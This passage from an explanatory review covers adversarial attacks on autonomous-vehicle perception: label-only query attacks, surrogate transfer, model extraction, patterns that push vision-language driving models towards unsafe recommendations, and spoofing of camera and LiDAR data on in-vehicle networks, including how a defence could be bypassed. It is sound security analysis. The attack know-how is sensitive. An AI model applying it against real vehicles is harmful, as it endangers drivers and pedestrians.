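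The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), uses only the model's output label. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original image. Each step goes a little sideways in a random direction and then a little closer to the original, and the attacker keeps the step if the label is still wrong. Over many steps, the noise comes to look like the original but still has the wrong label. The final changes to the original were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50.

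The Boundary Attack discards the model's answers for the steps it rejects, but *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those answers too. Starting from a point on the boundary, the method tries many small random changes and records +1 for each that gives a wrong label and −1 for each that gives the right one. It multiplies each change by its +1 or −1 and averages the results to estimate the gradient's direction. It then takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by a binary search between the new point and the original image, and repeats the process.

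On the toy detector, the attacker might start at a = −0.2, where the score is 0.1 and the detector misses the object. Halving the distance back to zero leads to the boundary at a = −0.1. There, lowering a slightly keeps the object hidden and raising it brings the object back, while b has the opposite effect. The attacker learns from this which way to move both values without seeing any scores. Changing both by 0.04 each is enough to reach the boundary, compared with 0.1 for a alone.

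These methods use most of their queries to make the change to the image smaller. An intruder on a data link could stop much earlier, because no human sees the image there. In one example from Brendel and colleagues, a picture that the model labelled a Dalmatian already looked like a cat to people after around 10,000 queries. An intruder who can replace whole frames may not need any queries, because they could send an old frame of an empty road, which contains no pedestrian to detect.

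### Query counts as waiting times

The table shows how long the published query counts would take at 30 queries a second. Some attacks had to produce one particular wrong label and others could produce any wrong label, so the rows are not a ranking of methods.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per image | Time at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | All scores | 31 to 197 (averages) | 1 to 7 seconds |
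| NES, chosen label (Ilyas and colleagues) | All scores | 11,550 (median) | 6 minutes |
| NES variant, chosen label (Ilyas and colleagues) | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | 28 minutes |
| NES variant, chosen label (Ilyas and colleagues) | Top label only | 2.7 million (median) | 25 hours |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label, smallest change (Brendel and colleagues) | Top label only | 1.2 million (average) | 11 hours |

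The three NES rows come from one group and one target network, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much scores help an attacker. Without any scores, the median number of queries rose more than 200-fold and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. A manufacturer that keeps scores out of its internal messages would make an attack slower, but the attack could still work.

Thirty queries a second is not unusually slow for this research. Google's online image service allowed the same rate, 1,800 requests a minute, when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote about it. Researchers have attacked such services without knowing the models behind them. Ilyas and colleagues made Google's service return a wrong label they had chosen, and Brendel and colleagues fooled two of Clarifai's models, which recognise brands and celebrities. The Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and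 most successful attacks on them used larger changes to the images.

Brendel and colleagues describe their attack as applicable to autonomous cars because outsiders can observe only a car's final decision. However, the attack requires the model's decision on any input the attacker chooses, which a car on the road does not provide.

### Improvements since 2025

Label-only attacks usually no longer need millions of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, and defenders can look for this repetition. At 30 queries a second, 30,000 queries take about 17 minutes.

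Much of the recent work refines ray search. A ray is a straight line leaving the original image in some direction, and the attacker uses repeated halving to find the distance along it at which the label changes. The best attack follows the ray with the shortest distance. For the toy detector, the distance is 0.1 if only a goes down, 0.067 if only b goes up, and 0.057 if both change equally. Measuring each distance takes several queries, so progress depends on choosing promising rays and measuring fewer of them.

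*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate models to suggest directions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues took a similar approach for attacks that use scores in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020). *GuidedRay* (September 2026) addresses the harder case where the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should output.

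These methods reduce the number of queries needed, but the attacker must still be able to query the model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, assumes the attacker can submit an input and receive the top label, as through an online service.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers attacks in which some queries are riskier for the attacker than others, a difference that matters more in a car than online. On a moving car, a query that makes the detector report a pedestrian might trigger hard braking and alert the driver. An earlier method that avoids risky queries makes about 10 million low-risk ones for every 1,000 risky ones, which would take almost four days at 30 queries a second. The newer method divides its queries between the two kinds more efficiently.

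### A detector returns a list

Most of the results so far are for classifiers, which return one set of scores for the whole image. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, and the length of the list can change from one query to the next.

To hide a pedestrian, the attacker has to identify that pedestrian's box in each new output, even if the box has moved or changed its label. Many detectors also produce several overlapping candidates for one object and keep only the best, so if the attack weakens that candidate, the next one may replace it. Creating a false object is hard to start because a detector that reports only boxes above a threshold gives no score for an object it does not yet detect, so the first probes return no information.

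In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao works through the detector's list of detected objects one box at a time. The target was a Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector, and the simulated attacker could see only labels and confidence scores. Gao first probed the whole image and found that slopes outside the box around a sign were close to zero. The final attack therefore enlarges each box slightly, shrinks the picture inside it to reduce the number of values, estimates slopes there, and scales the resulting pattern back up.

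Gao started with 200 images and changed them over ten rounds. The share of wrong results rose from 27% after the first round to 61% after the tenth. Across all ten rounds, the detector missed 37.7% of the signs and misclassified only 1.5%, probably because the attack aimed to lower the score of the reported label until the detector no longer reported the sign. Random changes of similar strength did much less damage, so the attack had used its queries to find something specific to the model. The test used still images and a detector running on a computer, without a vehicle or tracker.

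*Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of lists by attacking a classifier on pictures of German traffic signs, each already cropped to a single sign. The method adds a random pattern, subtracts it if adding does not help, and steers towards the wrong label with the highest predicted probability. It needed fewer rounds than the method it was based on. However, the researchers tested it on a two-layer network they had built themselves, which is far simpler than a detector that must find signs in a street scene.

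Attacks designed for detectors have improved recently. The tool in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) first looks for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to cause a detection, then changes only those. Given only box positions and labels, it matched or outperformed other black-box methods. When it also had confidence scores and guided the Square Attack, it cut the average change from 0.987 to 0.072, on a measure that counts altered pixels, with a similar success rate.

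*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the detector's scores to choose a patch's position, pattern and size on a tight query budget. The patch grows only when progress stalls. It suppressed detections strongly on two convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially on YOLOS, which uses the newer transformer design. The difficulty of attacking lists of detections therefore slows an attacker but does not protect a detector that the attacker can query freely.

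### Why a moving car is a poor place to query

At 50 km/h a car moves 46 centimetres between two frames, which breaks the two-sided difference's assumption that only the probe has changed. Suppose the score in the toy example rises by 0.05 between the two probes of a because the car has come closer to the object. The attacker reads 0.52 and then 0.53, instead of the 0.48 that a still scene would have given. The estimated slope is −0.5 when the true slope is 2, so the attacker moves a in the wrong direction.

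Larger probes or repeated measurements would reduce this error, but they would make the disturbance more visible or take more time. The attacker could also keep the scene constant by storing one frame and sending altered copies of it. The detector would then be processing an outdated image while the car kept moving, so a search lasting 100 seconds would probably end in a fault or a crash before it produced a useful pattern.

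Passive monitoring avoids these disturbances because the attacker changes nothing, but it gives much less information. Suppose that in ordinary driving a and b always rise and fall together. The attacker records a score of 0.5 when both are 0, 0.4 when both are 0.1, and 0.3 when both are 0.2. The true slopes of 2 and −3 fit these records, but so do slopes of −4 and 3. An attacker who believed the second pair would try to lower the score by raising a and lowering b. Changing each by 0.05 would instead raise the score from 0.5 to 0.75. More recordings of the same kind would not help, but one query that changes only a would identify the true slopes.

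Camera images have the same problem on a far larger scale. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together as the light or the viewing angle changes, and ordinary frames almost never contain the faint, precise patterns that mislead a network. Recorded outputs could still show when a detection is close to the threshold, so that a crude change might be enough, and they can help train a surrogate model.

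Querying is much more plausible on a parked vehicle, if the driving computer keeps running, because the scene can stay the same and no steering or braking reveals the attack. It is easier still on a car of the same model that the attacker owns, or on a bench unit, which is the same computer removed from a car or bought as a spare part and powered up on a workbench. In either case, the slowest attack in the table takes 25 hours and disturbs nobody.

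*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case as its clearest example of unlimited querying. In that case, the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside a protected area that keeps its parameters secret. Encryption prevents the attacker from copying the model, but the attacker can still send it inputs and read its outputs.

A pattern found in bench tests must also work while the car is driving. Most of the attacks above search for a change to one particular image, but a moving car produces a new image every 33 milliseconds. Research that Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite has found "universal" patterns that mislead a model on most of a set of images. To find one, the attacker would have to search over many scenes, and the query counts for single images do not include that work.

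### What access do published results assume?

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by the attacker's access to the target and data. They considered whether the attacker can query the target interactively, and whether each query returns only the top label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label. They also considered how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

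The first two distinctions can be applied to the positions that an intruder might hold in a car.

| Situation | Can the attacker query? | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Bench unit, with the detector's object list readable | Yes | Usually one label and one score per object |
| Bench unit, with only the driver display visible | Yes | A few labels |
| Moving car, with the object list recorded | No, ordinary inputs only | Labels and scores, but not for chosen inputs |
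| Moving car, with access to the camera link only | No | Nothing directly |

Suya and colleagues divide attackers into those who can query a model interactively and those who get no feedback. An attacker who has only a recorded object list falls between the two groups, because they see the model's outputs but do not choose its inputs. Published success rates for query-based attacks do not apply to that attacker.

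Someone attacking a car can download large public collections of driving scenes that resemble, but don't match, the manufacturer's private training data. Suya and colleagues consider this combination of plentiful data and partial overlap perhaps the most relevant in practice, but they found no published attack designed for it, with or without queries. They suspect this is partly for technical reasons, and that methods from better-studied settings won't simply carry over.

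Researchers have also rarely studied feedback of one label and one score, which is roughly what a detector gives for each object. Among the 164 attacks, only the NES variant by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for an attacker who sees just the top scores. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to this setting, and their version clearly outperformed the NES variant. An existing attack that uses only labels did better still in most of the comparison. The 49,624 queries in the earlier table are therefore a poor safety margin for a car whose internal messages carry one score per object, because an attacker can ignore the score and use a better method.

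## Can an attack be prepared on a copy or a similar model?

An attacker who cannot query a car's model can prepare the attack on a surrogate and rely on it transferring to the car's model. Published success rates for such attacks on driving models range from 0.1% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers defined success and chose test examples.

### Why two models can share a mistake

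Two networks trained to recognise the same road signs usually end up with different parameters, because training starts from random values. They still have to separate the same categories, so their boundaries often lie in similar places, and an image that crosses one network's boundary may also cross the other's. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites this explanation for classifiers, although its own results with steering models went against it.

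Models can also share parts. Developers often start from a published vision network trained on a large image collection, then adapt it to driving. Two products that start from the same network may both keep some of its weaknesses.

An attack can transfer even if the surrogate is inaccurate. The toy detector from the previous section gives a score of 0.5 + 2a − 3b and reports an object when the score is above 0.3. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has learned 0.5 + 1.5a − 3.5b. Its slopes differ from the real ones but have the same signs, so the attacker lowers a and raises b, which is the same change that hid the object from the real detector.

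### Training a surrogate on the target's outputs

An attacker can make a surrogate more like the target by training it on the target's outputs, which researchers call model extraction. The attacker collects images, records what the target reports for each, and trains a new network to give the same answers. Nobody has to label the images by hand. The attacker can then compute the new network's gradient and use any white-box method on it.

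Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, tested attacks prepared on a copy for two driving tasks. They worked for a Bosch company and were developing a product that defends against such attacks, so they had an interest in showing the danger. For pedestrian detection, they queried the original model with synthetic images and trained a copy on its outputs. On a measure of overlap between predicted and true areas, the original scored 96.1% and the copy 85.7%. Using the fast gradient sign method, they needed 5% noise to fool the original when they computed the noise on the original itself, and 7% when they computed it on the copy.

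For their second copy, Lekkala and colleagues queried a sign classifier with images of random square blobs, which contained no signs. The correct sign was among the copy's top five predictions for 91.69% of test images. Adding noisy versions of some of the original dataset's images to the queries raised this to 94.47%. This is a lenient test, since it allows five predictions among only 43 kinds of sign. They do not report whether attacks prepared on this copy transferred, or how many queries they used for either copy.

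An intruder who can only monitor passively cannot choose the images, but can collect many of them quickly. At 30 frames a second, an hour of driving yields 108,000 images, more than three times the 33,805 on which Deng and colleagues trained their steering models. Many of the intruder's images are nearly identical, but they come from the target's own camera, which no public dataset can match exactly. The intruder needs both the images and the model's output for each one, because a recording of the detector's object list is of little use for training without the camera images that produced it.

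The recordings do not show how the target responds to altered images. In the previous section's passive recordings, a and b always rose together, and each joint rise of 0.1 lowered the score by 0.1. A surrogate that gives both values a slope of −0.5 fits these records perfectly. An attacker who trusts this surrogate raises both values. Raising each by 0.25 lowers the true score to 0.25, and the real detector misses the object. An attacker who knew the true slopes could have achieved this with a change of 0.05. By relying on the recordings, the attacker ends up exaggerating something that already happens on the road, such as fading light, instead of finding the small unnatural change that works best.

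An attacker with several surrogates can also use passive recordings to check which one agrees most closely with the target on the same frames. But none of the transfer experiments described below used a surrogate trained only on passive recordings, so how well such a surrogate would work against a vehicle's model is an open question.

### Printed signs and steering models

The best-known high success rates come from *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018). They trained two convolutional networks on the same collection of German traffic signs, prepared altered signs on one network, and tested them on the other. Some altered signs started as real traffic signs, some as company logos, and some as blank coloured discs to which the attack added a shape or text. Each was meant to be classified as one particular wrong sign.

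They printed two signs of each type, about 76 cm across, and drove towards them at roughly 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. The second network gave the intended wrong answer in 96.68% of frames for the best altered traffic sign and 97.71% for the best disc, but only 32.73% for the best logo. These percentages exclude frames in which the system detected no sign.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a larger set of alterations as digital images, and few of those transferred. The second network gave the intended wrong answer for 7.14% of the altered traffic signs, 14.28% of the logos and 3.33% of the discs. On the first network, the logos succeeded 85.71% of the time. The printed signs probably did much better because the researchers chose ones that had held up under simulated changes of light and viewing angle, and reported only the better of each pair. The printed-sign result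 therefore does not mean that nine out of ten alterations transfer, but it still matters because an attacker may need only one sign that works.

Deng and colleagues assumed an attacker inside the car, whose malware alters each image before the driving model receives it. They trained three networks to predict a steering angle from a single camera image: Nvidia's DAVE-2; Epoch, which had done well in a competition run by the online school Udacity; and an adapted version of the image classifier VGG16. They trained all three on the same Udacity recordings. An attack succeeded if it moved the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

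When the attacker had full knowledge of the target model, four of the five attack methods succeeded on more than 90% of images. Three of the five did not need the target's gradient while the car was driving, so an attacker could also prepare the malware on a different model. Prepared that way, these three methods succeeded only about 4% of the time on average.

The best transfer result came from a universal pattern, a single fixed change that the malware adds to every frame. A pattern prepared on VGG16 succeeded on 30.0% of images against DAVE-2, while one prepared on Epoch succeeded on only 5.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that universal patterns did relatively well because they distorted the image more. If so, an intruder on a data link could make larger changes, although the researchers point out that a driver might notice crude ones if the car's screen shows the camera picture.

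Another method used a second network to generate a new alteration for each image. It never exceeded 2.5% on another model, even though the alterations looked like lane markings, which any steering model should rely on.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most alterations in both failed to transfer. The digital ones in *DARTS* succeeded 3% to 14% of the time, not far from the 4% average for the steering models. The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because that average is compared with results from a few hand-picked signs.

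Transfer was also poor in a more recent experiment. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a paint pattern for a vehicle that makes other cars misjudge its position. They tested it on three detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from camera images. By the third frame, the pattern had shifted the vehicle's apparent position by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on the detector they designed it for, but by at most 0.13 metres on the other two.

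### A hijacked route and a feedback loop

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report 100% success against models they had not used to prepare the attack, but they measured success differently. In their attack, JackZebra, a car drives ahead of the victim and shows patterns on a rear screen to lead it along a route the attacker has chosen. The score is the share of that route that the victim drives. Because the attacker's route and the victim's own route start at the same point, a victim that ignored the screen could still score above zero.

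They prepared the patterns on one version of TCP, a published model that predicts the path a car should take, and tested them in simulation on two other versions. The first drove the attacker's entire route in all four tests. The second, apparently a version they had trained further, drove 100%, 89.19%, 100% and 79% of it.

The models also all use the same type of vision network, ResNet-34, and differ mainly in the later layers that turn its output into driving decisions. An attacker who knew only that the victim used a camera would have no reason to expect their own model to match the victim's so closely.

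JackZebra also uses feedback to correct errors. A camera on the lead car tracks how the victim turns, and software picks a stronger or weaker pattern from a prepared set. When the software switched patterns, the first victim's steering changed in the intended direction between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the route. The attack still completed every route, because later patterns could make up for earlier failures. An intruder who can read the steering angle on the CAN bus might be able to build a similar feedback loop inside the car, although Sun and colleagues did not test this. The malware that Deng and colleagues studied had no such feedback.

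### Driving models that use language

A vision-language model combines a vision network with a language model, so it can describe a road scene in words or recommend what the car should do. Early results suggested that attacks prepared on one such model hardly worked on others. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about driving scenes, using images altered with the help of a seventh model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The largest loss of accuracy was about seven percentage points, when the driving model Dolphins fell from 42.52% to 35.47% on one set of questions. Several scores did not change. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target model, the attack cut the accuracy of the general-purpose model LLaVA-v1.6 from 73.59% to zero on another set of questions.

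Researchers have since designed attacks specifically for driving. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents one that aims to disrupt the model's whole chain of decisions. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, describe it as the first black-box attack tailored to vision language models for driving, and say it made the vehicle complete less of its route.

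Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found much stronger transfer than Hua and colleagues had. In a simulator, Fernandez's team put one pattern on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and another on a motorway billboard. They built each pattern for one of three models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) with about 6,000 queries, then showed it to the other two. They counted how often the model recommended a particular unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian.

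At the crossing, the patterns succeeded 71.7% to 84.4% of the time on the model they were meant for and 58.3% to 72.1% on the others. Success rates were slightly higher on the motorway. Fernandez and colleagues do not report how often the models recommended the same unsafe action with no pattern in view, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues' attack on video alters the frames that best match a description of the scene, concentrating on road users and other objects. It then disturbs the moving regions so that consecutive frames fit together less well. They computed the changes on two surrogate models and tested them on three others. The attack succeeded on 46.2% to 84.2% of 800 videos from one driving dataset, and on 47.1% to 96.5% of 85 scenes from another. On both datasets, the attack succeeded least often against Dolphins, the only one of the three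 tested models trained specifically for driving.

An attack counted as a success whenever the model's descriptions before and after it shared less than half their words. In one example, Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but after the attack it described one that kept driving. That mistake could be dangerous, but a correct description in different words would also have counted. Bin Jahlan and colleagues did not test whether any vehicle would have driven differently.

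All three sets of experiments tested Dolphins against attacks prepared on other models, and the results varied widely. Dolphins lost at most seven points of accuracy in *AutoTrust*, failed the word-overlap test on almost half the videos, and recommended the unsafe action more than 60% of the time in the simulator. The experiments used different attacks as well as different measures, so the measures alone cannot explain the whole gap. A threat analysis therefore cannot quote a single "transfer rate" for Dolphins.

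### Does task, architecture or training data explain the differences?

The table sets the main results side by side. The middle column gives results when the attacker prepared the attack on the target itself.

| Experiment | Measure of success | Attack prepared on the target | Attack prepared on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifiers, digital logos (Sitawarin and colleagues) | One chosen wrong sign | 85.71% | 14.28% |
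| Sign classifiers, printed traffic signs (Sitawarin and colleagues) | One chosen wrong sign, in frames with a detection | 92.82% (average of two) | 96.68% (better of two) |
| Steering models (Deng and colleagues) | Steering moves by more than 0.3 | 96.3% to 100% | 0.1% to 30.0% |
| 3D detectors (Ju and colleagues) | Shift in apparent position | 0.43 to 0.68 m | 0.13 m at most |
| TCP driving models (Sun and colleagues) | Share of the attacker's route driven | 92.9% (average of 39 routes) | 79% to 100% (four routes) |
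| Vision-language models, simulator (Fernandez and colleagues) | One chosen unsafe recommendation | 71.7% to 85.7% | 58.3% to 74.3% |
| Vision-language models, video (Bin Jahlan and colleagues) | Less than half the words in common | Not tested | 46.2% to 96.5% |

Shared training data does not guarantee that an attack will transfer between models. The two sign classifiers shared a training set, as did the three steering models, yet most attacks developed on one model failed against another. An attacker who trains a surrogate on public driving data might therefore fail even if that data exactly matched the manufacturer's private data.

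The type of task does not explain the differences either. Attacks on the TCP models, which predict numbers (the coordinates of points along a path), transferred well, while most digital attacks on the sign classifiers did not. These results do not fit the suggestion by Deng and colleagues that attacks transfer less well between models that predict a number, such as a steering angle, than between classifiers, because models that predict numbers may fit the same data in quite different ways.

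Similar architecture fits more of the evidence. Transfer was strong between the closely related TCP models and weak between the 3D detectors, which convert camera images into a map of the surroundings in different ways. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer between the same two models can depend on which one the attack was prepared on. The universal pattern prepared on VGG16 succeeded on 30.0% of images against DAVE-2, while the one prepared on DAVE-2 succeeded on only 2.6% against VGG16.

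Fernandez and colleagues attribute the strong transfer in their experiments mainly to shared vision networks. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD together because both use networks based on CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, and regard OmniDrive's vision network as partly isolated. Their success rates do not clearly support this explanation. At the crossing, patterns transferred between Dolphins and LeapVAD succeeded 62.1% or 65.2% of the time, depending on the direction, compared with 68.5% or 72.1% between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. LeapVAD and OmniDrive also had the higher success rates on the motorway. The paper bases its argument on "transfer rates", in which each result is meant to be divided by the pattern's success rate on its original model, but at least one of them uses a different divisor.

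No experiment in the table changed only one of these factors and kept the attack and the measure of success the same. Architecture seems to matter, but the evidence does not show how much. For a particular vehicle, the most informative test would be to prepare many alterations on several surrogates and then try them on the vehicle's actual model, as an attacker with a bench unit could do.

### How much does secrecy protect?

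Deng and colleagues conclude that developers should keep their models' architecture and settings confidential. Their results support this when the attacker has no access to the target's outputs, since success fell from above 96% to about 4% for the methods they tested under both conditions. Secrecy seems to protect much less once an attacker can query the model. For the pedestrian detector, Lekkala and colleagues needed only slightly more noise with their copy than with the original, though this is a single result from people developing a defence product.

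Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy or rent a car of the targeted type, query its classifier and train a close imitation, so they treat full knowledge of the model as a realistic assumption. Querying a production car is harder than it sounds, because the attacker still needs a way to feed in images and read the results. But the attacker can do all of this before breaking into the victim's car.

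An attacker who has the driving computer on a workbench may be able to extract its model instead of training a similar one. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could take full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by disturbing its power supply, which gave them access to protected code and data. In *BarraCUDA*, another group recovered the parameters of neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that small Nvidia graphics processors gave off while running them. These processors belong to a family sold for robots and other embedded devices, and did not come from a production car. Both methods require physical access and specialist equipment, so they are poorly suited to an attack on a stranger's car. However, an attacker who recovers the model from one unit can use it to prepare attacks on others that run the same version.

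How many other cars the attack could work on depends partly on suppliers. Companies such as Mobileye sell camera-based driver-assistance systems to many manufacturers. If two brands use the same model, an attacker can study the cheaper car and attack the more expensive one. Manufacturers may order their own versions, with different cameras or further training, and outsiders rarely know how much the models differ. The results for TCP suggest that further training alone may not protect a brand, since the attacker's patterns still led the second victim along at least 79% of each route.

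A copy takes time to make and can go out of date. Sun and colleagues designed their transfer test to represent a software update that leaves the attacker with an old model. Their patterns mostly still worked on the new model, but both models had the same type of vision network. The poor transfer between 3D detectors suggests that an update that replaces the design might weaken the attack more. Neither group followed a commercial system through successive updates, so these results don't show how long a copy would stay useful.

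An intruder who still has access to the car can check whether the copy needs replacing by running it on newly recorded frames and comparing its outputs with the car's. This would reveal a large change in the car's model. Matching outputs would be less conclusive, because the two models could agree on ordinary frames and still respond differently to an altered one.

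## What have experiments on data links inside vehicles shown?

An attacker who can rewrite data on an internal link can send the model a picture of something else instead of searching for a pattern that confuses it. In several of the experiments below, attackers did this without queries, a surrogate or any knowledge of the model. In these experiments, the attacks changed how simulated cars and small robots drove, but not how a full-sized car did.

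### A stop sign in the camera stream

In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) consider a thief who wants to stop a vehicle safely to steal it or its cargo. To do this with direct commands, the thief would have to get past the gateway to the CAN bus and then coordinate the brakes, gears and engine. It may be easier to send the ADAS a fake camera image of a stop sign so that it stops the vehicle.

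The test platform was a Kia Niro with added sensors, including a front camera that sent uncompressed video over Ethernet to a PC in the car. In the attack scenario, the video is not encrypted or authenticated, and the attacker has taken over an ECU on the same Ethernet network and reached a man-in-the-middle position between the camera and the driving computer. The attacker has no access to the CAN bus and never touches the car.

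Peri and Wool built a tool that inserts a stop sign or a red light into a camera's video in three ways. The first pauses the camera, sends complete fake frames, and then restarts the camera. The second replaces only a horizontal stripe of the frame. This works because each frame travels as 263 packets of image data, each holding four or five rows of pixels, and the tool can get its own packets to the receiver before the camera's. A detector needed a stripe of 135 rows out of 1,216 to recognise the stop sign reliably, but only 65 rows for the red light. The third method copies a stripe from the previous genuine frame and pastes the sign into it, so the surroundings look right but are one frame old.

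The experiment used MobileNet, an off-the-shelf detector, in place of the driving system. MobileNet recognised the inserted signs and lights, but no driving system acted on them and the car did not stop. Peri and Wool argue that extra sensors would not prevent the attack, because many driving systems respond as a precaution to a confident detection from a single sensor. They base this on earlier research with projected images and did not test it on the Kia.

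The attacker in this experiment had to know the video's format and timing, but nothing about the detector except that it recognises stop signs. A more accurate detector would not help against this attack, since it would recognise the fake sign more reliably.

Peri and Wool also tried to detect the fakes. They built four checks on the data sent with each frame, such as its number and time stamp, and three that compare consecutive images. Together, these checks easily caught a crude attack that kept repeating one picture. On a public collection of driving videos, the colour and movement checks detected the pasted sign no better than guessing, because it changed too little of the picture. The colour check did somewhat better on the team's own recordings when the pasted object was a stop sign.

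### Changing the width of every frame

Peri and Wool recommend a defence that makes the camera's output unpredictable. A separate unit requests a slightly different, randomly chosen width from the camera for each frame. Using b random bits per frame gives 2ᵇ possible widths, two pixels apart, so three bits give eight widths from 1,936 pixels down to 1,922.

A complete fake frame of the wrong width triggers an alarm. A fake stripe or pasted sign does not, because the frame still carries the correct width, but the picture comes out distorted. The pixels arrive as one long sequence, which the receiver cuts into rows. If the fake rows are six pixels longer than the real ones, each row starts six pixels further along than the row above. Over 135 rows, this adds up to a sideways shift of 810 pixels. The colours can also change, and in one example the sign turned green. MobileNet almost never recognised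 a sign distorted this way, and most of the exceptions came when the widths differed by only two pixels.

The chance that a stripe or pasted sign has the right width is 1/2ᵇ, or one in eight with three bits. Complete frames have better odds. The camera sometimes applies a new width one frame late, so the check has to accept either of the last two widths requested. The chance of catching a single fake frame is therefore

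(1 − 1/2ᵇ)²,

which is 77% for three bits. In tests with the car, the check caught about 73%.

According to Peri and Wool, the sign must stay in view for at least about 2.5 seconds to stop a vehicle, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest undetected run of complete fake frames was four, which would last 0.2 seconds, and runs of that length had a probability of about 0.2%. Stripes and pasted signs lasted at most 0.15 seconds. The camera recorded at 5 frames a second, and the researchers converted the results to 20. At the recorded rate, a stop would need 13 frames, still well above the four-frame run they measured.

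Peri and Wool also calculate that with two possible widths, an attacker who has to guess would wait about 15 million years on average for 52 matches in a row. This figure applies to stripes and pasted signs. An attacker who can read the requests sent to the camera could prepare one fake for each width and send the one that fits, which Peri and Wool acknowledge would defeat the defence. They assume that the attacker controls the video channel but not the channel that carries commands to the camera. This is a strong assumption, since their own tool pauses the camera by sending it a command.

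### Invented objects and scans played backwards

In *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can access only the raw data of a single LiDAR sensor. They might get this access through a malicious update or hardware that someone tampered with before it reached the car manufacturer. They do not know what software the car runs, what other sensors it has, or how high the LiDAR is mounted, although they can estimate the height from the LiDAR points on the ground.

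A LiDAR measures distance in a fixed set of directions. An attacker can change the distances but must leave the directions almost unchanged, or the data will no longer fit the sensor's format. Hallyburton and colleagues also kept the number of points and the packet timing within limits that a simple integrity check would accept.

Researchers tested two attacks on Baidu's Apollo software in the Carla driving simulator. Neither requires the attacker to know what is around the car. In the first, the attacker inserts the shape of an object into the car's distance data, keeps it steady until the tracker accepts it, and then moves it towards the car faster and faster. Apollo braked hard to avoid it. In the second, the attacker stores recent scans and plays them back in reverse order, starting with the latest so that the scene does not jump. Apollo drove into a stopped car. Apollo was also using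 a camera in both cases. These were individual case studies, so they show that the attacks can work on Apollo but not how often.

The researchers used 36 recorded scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, two public driving datasets, to measure how often attacks succeeded. For these tests, they replaced Apollo with several simpler perception systems. They counted an attack as successful if it made the system detect danger where there was none.

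| Attack | LiDAR only (KITTI / nuScenes) | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR and camera, comparing 3D positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 3% / 2% |
| Scans played backwards | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 14% / 2% |
| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 0% / 1% |

The third attack does need awareness of the scene. The attacker runs a small detector on the stolen LiDAR data, picks a real object and changes its distance in the data. Checking against ordinary camera detections does not reveal the change, because an object that moves straight towards the camera stays in much the same part of the picture. The last column shows a defence that estimates each object's distance from the camera image alone and compares it with the LiDAR's. Hallyburton and colleagues write that this defence brings safety-critical incidents below 5% for all attacks,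 but their results include 14% for scans played backwards on KITTI. The defence also made the system miss more real objects, even without an attack.

These percentages are not crash rates, because the driving was recorded and the car could not react. They also exclude cases where a dangerous road looks safe, so an attack that deletes a pedestrian from the data scores close to zero however well it works.

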